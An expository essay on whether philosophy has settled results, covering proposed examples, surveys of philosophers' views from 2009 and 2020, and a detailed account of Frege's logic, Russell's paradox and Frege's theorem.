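# Case studies offered as settled results in philosophy

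## What it would take for a philosophical result to be settled

Philosophers have long argued over whether their subject makes progress, and those who think it does usually cite examples, most of them from the last century and a half. These include Gottlob Frege's system of logic (1879), Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof (1931), Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for formal languages (1933), Kenneth Arrow's theorem on collective choice (1951), Edmund Gettier's cases against a familiar definition of knowledge (1963), and Saul Kripke's argument, in lectures of 1970, that we can learn some truths only from experience even though they could not have been false. Admirers often call these results settled, but they use the word loosely. In the sense that matters for judging these examples, a result is settled when nearly everyone who works on the question accepts it, for reasons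 that no one can reject without serious difficulty.

### The complaint and the lists given in reply

The case studies respond to the complaint that philosophy never settles anything. In *What Philosophers Know*, Gary Gutting says that physicists can tell their students what physicists know, while philosophers can only tell theirs that some people think this and others think that. Lewis Ross, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, presents a more recent version of the complaint in *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026). Philosophers now divide their labor as scientists do and publish on ever smaller questions, yet they seldom take each other's findings on trust, and most publications seem to add to the disagreement. Ross himself is more hopeful. He looks for progress inside small research communities and suggests that in some sense many big questions may already have answers.

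A commenter in *Settled questions in philosophy*, a 2011 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that "settled" can mean that someone has the correct answer, or that the correct answer is uncontroversial and a newcomer can find it in a textbook. People who complain about philosophy usually mean the second.

In the blog post *Examples of Solved Philosophy* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell listed eight claims that he took to be at least as well established as most scientific results. Two of them reject forms of egoism: people can act for some good other than their own welfare, and reason does not require them always to put their own interests first. Another is that valuing tolerance need not lead to moral relativism. A stranger one is that a red herring can be evidence that all ravens are black. (The claim that all ravens are black is logically equivalent to the claim that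 everything that is not black is not a raven, and a red herring fits the second claim.) Chappell added four claims that he thought slightly more controversial, including that capitalism is not intrinsically just.

The first item on the list is that knowledge does not require certainty, and that a justified true belief may still fall short of knowledge. The second half rejects the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. An analysis of a concept states conditions that are individually necessary (everything under the concept meets each one) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all falls under the concept). Philosophers test an analysis by looking for a counterexample, a real or possible case that a general claim gets wrong. Suppose someone proposes that a bird is an animal that flies. Penguins are birds and do not fly, so flying is not necessary. Bats fly and are not birds,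 so it is not sufficient either.

The last of the eight claims is that it is necessary, but not analytic, that cats are animals. Philosophers use three distinctions to discuss such claims. A truth is *a priori* if people can know it without evidence from experience, as they know that 7 + 5 = 12, and *a posteriori* if they can know it only with such evidence, as they know the height of Everest. A truth is *necessary* if it would have held however things had been, and *contingent* if it holds but might not have. It is necessary that blue is a color, and contingent that a particular leaf is green. A truth is *analytic* if meaning alone makes it true ("all bachelors are unmarried") and *synthetic* if it is true partly because of how the world is. The first distinction concerns how we can know a truth, the second whether it could have been false, and the third what makes it true. The definitions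 don't guarantee that the same truths are a priori, necessary and analytic, though the logical positivists, who set much of the agenda in English-language philosophy from the 1920s through the 1950s, tended to assume that they are.

In the LessWrong discussion, Chappell used the example of cats to argue that there can be a gap between what a word's meaning guarantees and what is necessarily true. If the creatures we call cats turned out to be disguised robots, he said, we would conclude that cats are robots, not that there are no cats. So the meaning of "cat" does not guarantee that cats are animals. But given that they are animals, nothing that was not an animal could have been a cat. He thought the possibility of such a gap was more interesting than any particular instance of it.

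One reader of the original post thought that the claim about knowledge was a matter of defining a word, and that several other claims only solved problems philosophers had created. Chappell partly agreed. He said most of his items correct mistakes that untrained people easily make, but he saw no objection in that, since philosophers can settle a question if they can refute a common mistake about it. Another reader objected that plenty of people do not share the usual verdict on Gettier's cases. Chappell answered that such people have either misunderstood the case or have a subtly different concept of knowledge, and admitted that this makes the claim less interesting. The admission matters because if every dissenter automatically has a different concept, no dissent could count against the result. A third reader wondered whether agreement showed that philosophers had solved a problem or only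 that they would ostracize anyone who disagreed. By 2011 Chappell had decided that one of the four more controversial claims, that ultimate desires can be irrational, probably did not belong on the list, though he still thought it was true.

Gutting proceeded more slowly, by case studies, as historians of science do with Galileo or Darwin. He began with three achievements for which philosophers make some of their strongest claims: W. V. O. Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, Kripke's work on necessity, and Gettier's counterexamples. Gutting admires all three, but when he reads the texts closely he finds no decisive argument for the conclusions that the profession credits to them. He finds instead knowledge of distinctions and of where they apply. A reader can learn from Kripke how naming differs from describing while rejecting his wider account of reference.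 Gutting even holds that the decades of work after Gettier have shown "justified true belief" to be a sound characterization of knowledge over a wide domain, with limits that philosophers now understand better. This seems to conflict with the usual account, in which Gettier refuted it, but the two are compatible if a characterization can meet a lower standard than an analysis.

Gutting's method is limited in what it can show, because a founding text may fall short of proof and later writers may supply what it lacked. Nobody judges the theory of relativity by the arguments of 1905 alone. Still, Gutting was a sympathetic reader who looked for knockdown arguments where philosophers most often say they are, and he found none.

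Bryan Frances gives the longest list in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*. He thinks philosophers overlook how much they agree on because they spend their time on what they dispute. What he calls Reasons claims concern the reasons for or against a position, such as that general relativity is a serious challenge to presentism (the view that only the present exists), or that anyone who takes mind and body to be separate substances has trouble explaining how they interact. Basic claims are ones that philosophers find too obvious to mention, such as that a belief can be reasonable and false. Conditional claims link one view to another. For example, a philosopher who doubts that people ever share the same belief content may still accept that if they do, things outside their heads help to determine it.

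Frances guesses that over 90% of the relevant specialists would accept most of his Basic claims, but he did not poll them. Some of his Conditional examples would surely fail such a poll. One is that if consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong) is false, then virtue ethics is true. Frances attributes this claim to a philosopher who has already ruled out every theory based on duties, but a follower of Kant would reject it. The Reasons claims are more secure, but Frances concedes that agreeing that a view faces a serious objection leaves open whether the view is true. He also concedes that philosophers rarely answer a cutting-edge question and then remember the answer. In 2015, he says, they seldom knew the answers to the questions that had occupied their predecessors in 1915.

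### What the agreement is about

The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen wrote in 2004 that if most philosophers affirm any thesis, it is a negative one. His examples were that formalism (roughly, the view that mathematics is the manipulation of symbols by rules) is not the right philosophy of mathematics, and that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Physicists also disagree about fundamentals at the frontier, but they have a large body of uncontroversial theory behind them, whereas the cutting edge of philosophy, he wrote, "is pretty much the whole of it."

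David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), quotes this remark and restates it as the more exact thesis that philosophers have not achieved large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of their subject. The big questions of a period are those that people in the field would have called its big questions at the time, such as how mind relates to body or whether we have free will. Collective convergence is the growth in agreement, over the period, on whichever answer dominates at its end. It is large if it matches the convergence in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. Part of Chalmers's evidence is a 2009 survey that asked professional philosophers thirty questions, in which only one view drew more than 80% support.

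The thesis allows for convergence on smaller claims, and Chalmers accepts that this has happened. His two examples are again negative. One is Gettier's, and the other, which David Lewis argued for formally, is that the probability of "if A, then B" is not in general the probability of B given A. Chalmers also informally asked philosophers on the internet for arguments that nearly all their colleagues regard as successful. The nominations ranged from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to Bertrand Russell's refutation of one of Frege's axioms, and the great majority were arguments against some fairly specific view. This is partly because one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of cases that fit the claim will prove it.

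Philosophers disagree about whether negative results are minor. Lewis wrote that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively, but added that Gödel and Gettier may have done it. Van Inwagen allows such exceptions by treating what they established as minor theses. In *Knockdown Arguments* (2013), Nathan Ballantyne questions this classification. If "knowledge is justified true belief" is a substantive thesis, and philosophers believed it for centuries, then discovering that it is false looks substantive too. Ballantyne seems right, and Chalmers gives a better reason than van Inwagen's for modesty about negative results, which is that they fall far short of answering the big questions.

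### Decisive arguments and bridging premises

Chalmers defines a *consensus premise* as one that the community regards as undeniable, or as deniable only with very serious drawbacks. A few outliers may deny it, but disagreement cannot be widespread. A *decisive argument* uses only consensus premises and consensus steps of inference. Mathematicians and experimental scientists have such arguments for strong and surprising conclusions, but philosophers have few. Most philosophical arguments contain some premise that an opponent can reject without much embarrassment, and an opponent who dislikes the conclusion will reject it, reasoning from the falsity of the conclusion to the falsity of the premise.

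Both of Chalmers's terms describe what a community thinks, but experts might all accept a bad argument through shared bias, or fail to all accept a good one because some of them have never heard of it. Ballantyne prefers a standard of rationality. On his working definition, an argument is "knockdown" if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they did, would be strongly irrational not to accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. Even a knockdown argument can have a false conclusion. Ballantyne suggests that physicists before 1905 plausibly had knockdown arguments that a "luminiferous ether" carried light, but no such ether exists. A settled result can therefore become unsettled later, in philosophy as in physics.

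Borrowing premises from mathematics, where consensus is easy to find, does not usually remove the difficulty, because a theorem seldom establishes a philosophical conclusion by itself. The argument also needs a *bridging premise*, the extra assumption that connects a theorem, an observation or a verdict about a case to the philosophical claim.

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 makes a compact example. Suppose that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, that the members judge independently, and that each has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 101 voters the figure is about 0.98. Nobody disputes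 the arithmetic. One might then argue as follows:

1. If the members of a large group judge independently, and are on average more likely than not to be right, then the majority is very probably right.
2. Philosophers judge philosophical questions independently.
3. Philosophers are on average more likely than not to be right about them.
4. So when most philosophers agree on an answer, it is very probably true.

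The first line is mathematics, and the second and third are bridging premises. Julia Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, rejects the third. She thinks philosophers may well be independent enough, since they read each other constantly but rarely adopt a view just because a colleague holds it. But she doubts their competence, because people favor evidence for what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, and each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. Later studies suggest that high intelligence does not protect against this bias. Smith claims only that on many questions we lack good reason to think philosophers do better than a coin toss. If they do worse, the majority will usually be wrong. With *p* = 0.4, for example, a majority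 of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

One might object to Smith that years of criticism from opponents correct for bias, but that is a dispute about philosophers that no theorem about voting will resolve. Her doubt is also a reason to consider why people agree, and not just how many do, when deciding whether a result is settled.

### Kinds of result

The usual examples are different kinds of achievement, and they can fail in different ways. Frege's logic is a tool. Its notation is neither true nor false, and people adopt it because it lets them state and check inferences they could not handle before, whatever they think of Frege's purpose for it. Gödel and Arrow proved theorems, so any serious dispute about them is over the premises that connect the theorems to philosophical conclusions. Gettier's counterexamples rest on a verdict about a described case, and a reader who does not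 share the verdict will find little in the case to change their mind.

Kripke's main contribution here is the distinction between what is necessary and what we can know a priori. Someone who accepts one clear instance of the one without the other has accepted the distinction, and can then only argue about how much it matters. Russell's theory of phrases such as "the present king of France" is an analysis of what must hold for a sentence containing such a phrase to be true. Analyses are the most vulnerable of these achievements, because a single counterexample is enough to refute one. A result can also be the abandonment of a doctrine, such as the positivists' principle that a sentence which is not analytic has meaning only if experience could count for or against it. But because people also drop doctrines out of boredom, or because their defenders retire, an abandonment is a philosophical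 result only if an argument brought it about.

To judge any of these cases, one has to ask what exactly the claim is, which premise a critic could deny, who does deny it, and what larger question stays open if the claim is accepted. One item on Chappell's list is that whether God exists is independent of whether there is anything we really ought to do. A reader who took this to mean that God could have nothing to do with right and wrong called it wildly controversial. Chappell replied that he meant only that there could be such a thing as right and wrong whether or not God exists. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but a critic can still deny it by holding that obligations simply are divine commands. Chappell compared those who dispute the claim to people who dispute evolution without knowing what they are talking about. The comparison is unfair, since some philosophers of religion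 who know the arguments well do think that obligation depends on God. Even if Chappell's claim is accepted, it remains an open question what, if anything, makes it true that we ought to do one thing and not another.

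## How far philosophers agree, according to surveys

Before 2009, claims about what most philosophers believe were largely guesses. That year David Bourget and David Chalmers, the founders of an online index of philosophical writing called PhilPapers, put thirty questions to the regular faculty of 99 leading departments. *What do philosophers believe?* (2014) reports that 931 of the 1,972 people invited (47%) completed the survey. Bourget and Chalmers took most of the departments from a ranking of PhD programs in English-speaking countries. They added a few others, mostly in continental Europe, with comparable strength in analytic philosophy, the tradition that descends from Frege and Russell. Each question offered two to four options, such as "theism or atheism". Respondents could accept an option or lean toward it, and the headline percentages combine the two. They could also answer that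 the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they were undecided.

The second survey, which Bourget and Chalmers report in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, was much larger. They invited 7,685 philosophers, including many outside the English-speaking countries who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The survey now had 100 questions. Everyone was asked 40 of them, and each of the other 60, which were often more specialized, was assigned to a random sixth of respondents. People could volunteer to answer the rest, and about half went through all 100. For each question, the main 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped it or felt too unfamiliar with it, and they count a person who endorsed two answers under both.

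### What respondents said in 2020

Among the questions that asked people to choose a position, only two produced an answer near or above 80%. On the external world, 79.5% favored non-skeptical realism, the view that a world exists outside our minds and that we can know about it, and 81.7% thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances. (On a question with a different format, about which kinds of beings are conscious, 95.1% accepted that some adult humans are, and 88.6% that some cats are.) A few more answers passed 70%. For example, 75.1% thought capital punishment impermissible, 72.8% thought there is a priori knowledge, and 72.4% accepted scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories describe the world as it is.

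On 16 of the 40 questions that everyone answered, no option reached 50%. The traditional big questions range from a clear majority to almost nothing between the options:

| Question | Most popular answer | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? | No, 66.9% | Yes, 18.9% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and we could have it even if earlier causes determine everything we do, 59.2% | Yes, but only if they do not, 18.8% |
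| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 51.9% | No, 32.1% |
| Would you survive if a machine destroyed your body and rebuilt it from new matter? | No, 40.1% | Yes, 35.2% |
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology (duty-based ethics), 32.1% |

Respondents were nonetheless fairly optimistic about philosophy. When asked how much progress there is in philosophy, 3.8% said none, 46.6% a little and 41.7% a lot. When asked how much philosophical knowledge there is, 3.6% said none, 32.5% a little and 56.2% a lot. The low figures for "none" are weak evidence, since people who think philosophy achieves nothing seldom become philosophers. The question also left "progress" undefined. More respondents chose understanding (55.8%) than truth or knowledge (42.2%) as the most important aim of philosophy, so some of those who see a lot of progress may not mean that agreement is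 growing.

### Changes since 2009

To compare the 2009 and 2020 surveys, Bourget and Chalmers limited the 2020 respondents to the 648 who worked in 100 departments similar to those surveyed in 2009. They measured the change in an answer's support by subtracting its relative strength in 2009 from its relative strength in 2020, and they call the result its *swing*. An answer's relative strength is the percentage of respondents who endorse that answer alone, minus the average percentage for all the listed answers.

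One question concerned claims such as "Mary knows that the bank is open". Contextualists think that how good Mary's evidence must be for the claim to be true depends on the situation of the person making it. Relativists think it depends on who is assessing the claim, and invariantists think it depends on neither. In 2009, contextualism drew 40.1%, relativism 2.9% and invariantism 31.1%. The average was 24.7%, so the relative strength of invariantism was 31.1 − 24.7 = 6.4. In 2020 the figures were 42.4%, 2.6% and 21.0%, with an average of 22.0%, so its relative strength was 21.0 − 22.0 = −1.0. The swing is therefore −7.4 points, or −7.5 without rounding. Invariantism's share fell by more, 10.1 points, but part of that fall came from a drift away from all three listed answers.

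The next largest swings on the thirty questions were 6.7 points toward non-classical logic, 5.1 toward contextualism, and 4.4 toward the view that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong yet have no motivation to avoid it.

People who answered both surveys moved even less, with most swings under two points. The largest, 5.9 points, was toward letting a runaway trolley kill five people rather than turning it onto a side track where it would kill one. These are net figures, so two people who changed their minds in opposite directions cancel out. Still, departments seem to change partly because their membership changes. The comparable departments swung 4.3 points toward accepting a priori knowledge, while people who answered both surveys swung 1.5 points against it. Newcomers may hold a view because they met better arguments for it as students, or because the people who taught and hired them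 preferred it, and the figures fit either explanation.

No general survey seems to have replaced this one. In late 2025 PhilPapers still described the 2020 survey as its most recent.

### Ethicists on practical questions

The high figures for abortion and capital punishment fit a pattern that the philosopher Mark Boespflug found in two studies of ethicists. He was testing an argument for moral skepticism, that equally competent ethicists disagree so widely and evenly that none of them can claim to know who is right. For the first study, he recruited respondents through two popular philosophy blogs and analyzed the answers of 364 people with a graduate degree in philosophy, about nine in ten of them ethicists. Because blog readers who volunteer for a survey may be unusual, he then invited 136 ethicists from a random sample of 28 American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

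Among respondents to the first study who had an opinion, 91% said abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester, 82.5% in the second, but only 51% in the third. Of those who claimed expertise on punishment, 85% wanted capital punishment to be illegal. In the second study, 98% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone thought slavery was immoral. But respondents to the first study split almost evenly over which general theory of ethics is correct, and no theory had a majority in the second, although virtue ethics drew 42.5%. The second study was so small that each respondent accounted for two percentage points, so it is better evidence for the broad pattern than for any particular figure.

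One objection is that the ethicists agree because they share a political outlook, since liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one in both studies. Boespflug replies that people who merely followed the group would not divide so evenly over ethical theory, and that if ethicists reach the same practical conclusion from rival theories, their judgments are partly independent. He adds that conservatives often departed from conservative positions. In the first study, 80% of them supported background checks for all gun sales, 55% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and 47% wanted capital punishment to be illegal.

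The reply works better for some questions than for others. Only 11% of the conservatives in the first study thought first-trimester abortion should generally be legal, compared with 91% of all respondents with a view, so politics predicts opinion on abortion very well. In the second study, nearly all of Boespflug's percentages for conservatives are multiples of 25, which suggests that the study included about four conservatives. Even if conservative ethicists think for themselves, that doesn't show that the liberal majority does.

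A newer survey, *Bioethicists Today* (2024), covered 824 bioethicists in the United States. They were more likely than the American public to think abortion permissible, but less likely to approve of compensating organ donors. Their general moral commitments also predicted their views on particular issues. This is some evidence that theory affects ethicists' views on practical questions, though politics could have shaped the commitments themselves.

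### From agreement to a settled result

A survey can show that most philosophers accept a result, but not that they have compelling reasons to. The PhilPapers Surveys are also poorly suited to finding the results philosophers agree on most. For the first survey, Bourget and Chalmers picked widely discussed topics, and philosophers seldom go on discussing what they all accept. For the second, they wanted questions that suited a multiple-choice format and that at least half the people they invited would recognize. The full list in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* contains nothing on whether Gödel's proofs are valid or whether Arrow's conditions really conflict. The organizers considered asking whether people's ultimate motive is always self-interest, but left the question out (PhilPapers 2020). Although a question's absence from the list does not show that philosophers have settled it, the surveys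 probably understate how much philosophers agree on, just as a poll of physicists about the interpretation of quantum mechanics would make physics look far less settled than it is.

The respondents were also not a random sample. In 2020, specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and neighboring fields were overrepresented by about half. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for specialty and gender, few results moved by more than three points, though the share who think that no contradiction could be true fell by more than nine. They could not correct for unknown reasons for not answering. About 80% of respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the criticism that the questions were skewed toward certain traditions and that the options often overlapped or left views out. The skew toward analytic philosophy matters less for the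 usual examples of settled results, because most of them come from that tradition too. A philosopher from another tradition might still ask why agreement among analytic philosophers should count for so much.

Specialists sometimes disagree sharply with other philosophers. In 2020, among respondents who chose either theism or atheism, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other respondents. Two thirds of all respondents accept atheism, but it is far from settled if a settled answer needs the support of nearly everyone who works on the question. However, religious people are probably more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, so the specialists' view may owe little to their expertise. Specialists are also somewhat more likely to reject the choice on offer. Bourget and Chalmers found that in 2009, 38.8% of the relevant specialists declined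 to choose between empiricism, the view that knowledge comes mainly from experience, and rationalism, the view that it comes mainly from reason.

A philosopher's verdict on a case can depend on the order in which questions are asked. The 2020 survey included the trolley case and a variant in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Among respondents who would not push him, 83.6% said to turn the trolley if they considered that case first, but only 67.1% did if they considered the footbridge first. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no clear effect of order, so most answers are probably more stable than this. But several famous results in philosophy rest on verdicts about described cases, and philosophical training evidently does not make all such verdicts stable.

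A view can also seem more popular than it is. Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict its results, and many of the predictions were badly wrong. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that what a profession treats as received wisdom depends less on what its members believe than on what they think the others believe. If most philosophers wrongly thought that most of their colleagues were physicalists, someone who denied that the mind is physical would have to argue harder than someone who affirmed it. A survey can correct this mistake, but it can't show whether people hold a popular view for good reasons or because it is in fashion.

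### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Two surveys eleven years apart provide little evidence about whether philosophers converge in the long run. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* Chalmers imagines surveys of philosophers from 1809 and 1909, and similar ones in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Since nobody ran them, he compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the coming century. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, a short introduction to questions such as whether matter exists and what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and they have come close on almost none.

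The comparison is a little unfair to philosophers. Hilbert wanted problems that mathematicians could hope to solve, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had often gone unanswered for centuries. Russell also remarked that once people can have definite knowledge of a subject, they stop calling it philosophy, so solved problems tend to drop off lists of philosophical problems. Chalmers answers that psychology, logic, linguistics and economics resolved only a small fraction of philosophy's big questions in 1809 or 1909 after splitting off from it. That seems right, though nobody has counted the questions.

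Hilbert's first problem belongs partly to mathematics and partly to philosophy. It concerns the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite collection is larger than the collection of whole numbers but smaller than the collection of all the points on a line. Gödel showed that the hypothesis can't be refuted from the standard axioms of set theory if they are consistent, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that it can't be proved from them either. Mathematicians accept both results. Whether the hypothesis is nevertheless definitely true or false is a philosophical question. In a 2020 survey, 37.7% of the philosophers who answered that question thought it was, 28.7% thought it was neither definitely true nor definitely false, and the rest gave some other answer.

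## Frege's logic and the failure of his attempt to derive arithmetic from it

For most of its history, logic in Europe was largely the theory of the syllogism, which Aristotle founded. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises of forms such as "all A are B" or "some A are not B". The theory works well when each sentence has one word of generality, such as "all" or "some", but it has no general way to handle sentences with two. For example, "Every student read some book" is true even if each student read a different book, while "Some book was read by every student" is true only if they all read the same one. The second sentence implies the first, but not the reverse.

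When a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked for problems that philosophers had solved, Garfield and Heck (2005) each named one. Jay Garfield chose the question of whether the argument from design can prove that a deity exists. He thought Hume had shown that it can't, but admitted that not everyone was convinced. Richard Heck chose the difference between the two sentences about students. Heck said that philosophers used to spend a lot of time on this problem and that Frege gave the broad outlines of a solution in 1879.

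### Functions, variables and quantifiers

Frege began by replacing the division of sentences into subject and predicate with the idea of a function, which he borrowed from mathematics. Traditional grammar makes Brutus the subject of "Brutus killed Caesar" and Caesar the subject of "Caesar was killed by Brutus", though both sentences report the same event. The Philosophers' Magazine uses this example to introduce Frege's logic. In mathematics, the expression *x*² + 1 has different values when different numbers, or *arguments*, replace *x*. Similarly, removing "Brutus" from "Brutus killed Caesar" leaves "*x* killed Caesar", which becomes a true sentence if we replace *x* with "Brutus" and a false one if we replace it with "Cleopatra". Removing both names leaves "*x* killed *y*", a function of two arguments.

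A *quantifier* states how many things a function is true of. In modern notation, ∀*x* means "for every *x*" and ∃*y* means "there is a *y* such that". Let L*xy* mean that *x* loves *y*, and imagine a world that contains only Ann and Bob, who each love only themselves. ∀*x*∃*y* L*xy* means that everyone loves someone, who may be a different person in each case. This is true, because Ann loves Ann and Bob loves Bob. ∃*y*∀*x* L*xy* means that there is a single person whom everyone loves. This is false, because Bob does not love Ann and Ann does not love Bob.

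This small world proves that the first formula does not imply the second. The reverse inference is valid, because if everyone loves Ann, then everyone loves someone. The order of the quantifiers matters in philosophy, where someone might argue that every event has a cause, so there must be one cause of all events. That argument moves from ∀∃ to ∃∀ without justification.

Frege published this logic in *Begriffsschrift, a formula language, modeled upon that of arithmetic, for pure thought* (1879), an 88-page booklet. The editor of the English translation calls it perhaps the most important single work ever written in logic. It contains quantifiers, a logic of "not" and "if", and a purely logical definition of what it is for one thing to follow another in a series. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* describes its system as the first fully axiomatic one for logic. We would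 now call it a *formal system*, a language with axioms and rules so explicit that a machine could check any proof in it.

Besides Frege, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student O. H. Mitchell also discovered the quantifier. Mitchell published quantifiers in 1883, and Peirce gave a full account in 1885. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Deductive Logic* (1995), Peirce did not know of Frege's work and had published part of the idea in 1870. He wrote Π for "every" and Σ for "some", and distinguished ΠΣ from ΣΠ just as we distinguish ∀∃ from ∃∀. W. V. O. Quine's remark in a popular textbook that logic had been a great subject since 1879 provoked Hilary Putnam into defending Peirce (Odland 2025).

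Putnam (1982), in *Peirce the Logician*, credits Frege with discovering quantifiers four years before Peirce, but compares him to Leif Erikson, who reached America before Columbus without most Europeans hearing about it. As far as Putnam knew, nobody but Frege ever published a paper in Frege's two-dimensional notation, while leading logicians of the early twentieth century proved famous results in Peirce's. Peirce, however, offered no system of axioms. The double discovery is good evidence that quantifiers suit the inferences themselves and not just one philosopher's purposes, since Peirce came to them from algebra and an interest in relations, and Frege from an interest in what numbers are.

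### Numbers and Basic Law V

Kant had held that arithmetic is a priori but synthetic. He thought that logic and definitions alone do not give us knowledge of it, and that we also need a faculty he called intuition. Frege disagreed. He counted a truth as analytic if someone could prove it from general laws of logic and definitions, and he set out to show that the truths of arithmetic are analytic in this sense. This view is *logicism*. (Frege did not extend it to geometry, where he thought that Kant was right.)

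In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege observed that a statement of number is about a concept. The same soldiers may be one army, five divisions or 25 regiments, so we can't ask how many there are without saying how many of what. He also saw that we can compare numbers without counting. A waiter who lays one knife beside each plate knows that there are as many knives as plates, whether or not he knows how many there are. Writing #F for "the number of Fs", we can put the point like this:

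#F = #G if and only if the Fs and the Gs correspond one to one.

Philosophers call this Hume's Principle, because Frege quoted a passage from Hume in support of it. But Frege did not think it could define number. It states when the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs, he said, but does not determine whether the number of Fs is Julius Caesar. Nobody thinks that it is, but Frege wanted a definition from which we could work that out.

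So he defined numbers as *extensions*. The extension of a concept is roughly the set of things that fall under it, and Frege took the number of Fs to be the extension of the concept "corresponds one to one with the Fs". The number two is then, roughly, the set of all pairs. This definition is only as good as the theory of extensions behind it, which Frege supplied in *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893) with an axiom that he called Basic Law V:

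ext(F) = ext(G) if and only if ∀*x*(F*x* ↔ G*x*).

In words, two concepts have the same extension if and only if exactly the same things fall under both. For example, "number that gives 5 when added to 4" and "number that gives 5 when added to 2²" have the same extension. Frege derived Hume's Principle from this law, and arithmetic from Hume's Principle. He wrote in the preface that if anyone disputed one of his laws, it would be this one.

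### Russell's paradox

The law looks harmless, but it leads to a contradiction in a few steps.

1. Let R be the concept of being the extension of some concept that one does not fall under. The extension of "horse" falls under R, because it is not a horse.
2. R has an extension of its own. Call it *r*.
3. Suppose that *r* falls under R. Then *r* is the extension of some concept F that *r* does not fall under. But *r* is also the extension of R, so F and R have the same extension. By Basic Law V, the same things fall under both. Since *r* does not fall under F, it does not fall under R either, which contradicts the supposition.
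4. So *r* does not fall under R. But then *r* is the extension of a concept, namely R, that it does not fall under. That is the condition for falling under R, so *r* does fall under R after all.

In Frege's logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so his system proves that 0 = 1 along with everything else.

We can see the trouble more directly by counting. In a world of three objects, there are 2³ = 8 ways to divide the objects into those that fall under a concept and those that do not. Basic Law V requires a different extension for each of the eight, but extensions are themselves objects, and there are only three. Adding objects does not help, since 2ⁿ is always larger than *n*, and Georg Cantor had proved a similar result for infinite collections.

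Bertrand Russell reported the problem in a letter, *BR to Gottlob Frege, 16 June 1902*, in which he said he agreed with Frege "in all essentials" and had met a difficulty at just one point. He described a predicate that is true of exactly those predicates that are not true of themselves, and then the class of all classes that do not belong to themselves. The version about classes produces a contradiction in Frege's system. A concept there cannot fall under itself, but an extension is an object, so it may or may not fall under the concept whose extension it is. The second volume of *Basic Laws* was already in press. Frege added an appendix, which began by saying that "hardly anything more unfortunate can befall a scientific writer" than to have a foundation of his work shaken once it is finished. He also proposed a repair, but Quine later showed that it works only if there is at most one object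 in the world, which is too few for arithmetic.

Frege eventually gave up logicism. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to save it in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13) by sorting things into types, but they had to assume that there are infinitely many things, which does not look like a law of logic. David Hilbert responded to the paradoxes by seeking a proof that mathematics is consistent.

The derivation is as close to a decisive argument as philosophers get, and Frege accepted it at once. Strictly, though, it refutes only the combination of Basic Law V and the rest of his logic. Richard Heck proved in 1996 that the law is consistent if one sharply limits which conditions define concepts, but the resulting arithmetic is much weaker. Others prefer to accept the contradiction and change the logic so that not everything follows from it. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 12.4% of those who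 answered thought that some contradictions are actually true.

### What survived

Frege needed Basic Law V to prove Hume's Principle but made no essential use of it afterwards. His proofs therefore show that the usual axioms of arithmetic follow from Hume's Principle alone in *second-order logic*, which has quantifiers over concepts ("for every F") as well as objects. Philosophers now call this result Frege's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998), it went unnoticed for decades. Charles Parsons pointed out in 1965 that Hume's Principle was strong enough to yield the axioms, Crispin Wright carried out most of the derivation in 1983, and Heck showed in 1993 that Frege had in effect already given it.

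The proof starts from three definitions. Zero is the number of things that are not identical to themselves, of which there are none. A number *n* comes next after *m* if some concept applies to *n* things, and *m* of them remain when one is left out. For example, two people wrote *Principia Mathematica*, and leaving out Russell leaves one, so two comes next after one. Finally, *n* is a natural number if it has every property that zero has and that, whenever a number has it, the next number has too.

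Some of the axioms are now easy to prove. Zero does not come after any number, because we can't leave one thing out when there are none. The principle of mathematical induction, that a property belongs to all natural numbers if it belongs to zero and always passes from one number to the next, follows almost immediately from the definition of a natural number. To show that different numbers never have the same successor, suppose that the Fs and the Gs correspond one to one. If we leave out one F and one G, we can still match up the rest, so by Hume's Principle the number of remaining Fs equals the number of remaining Gs.

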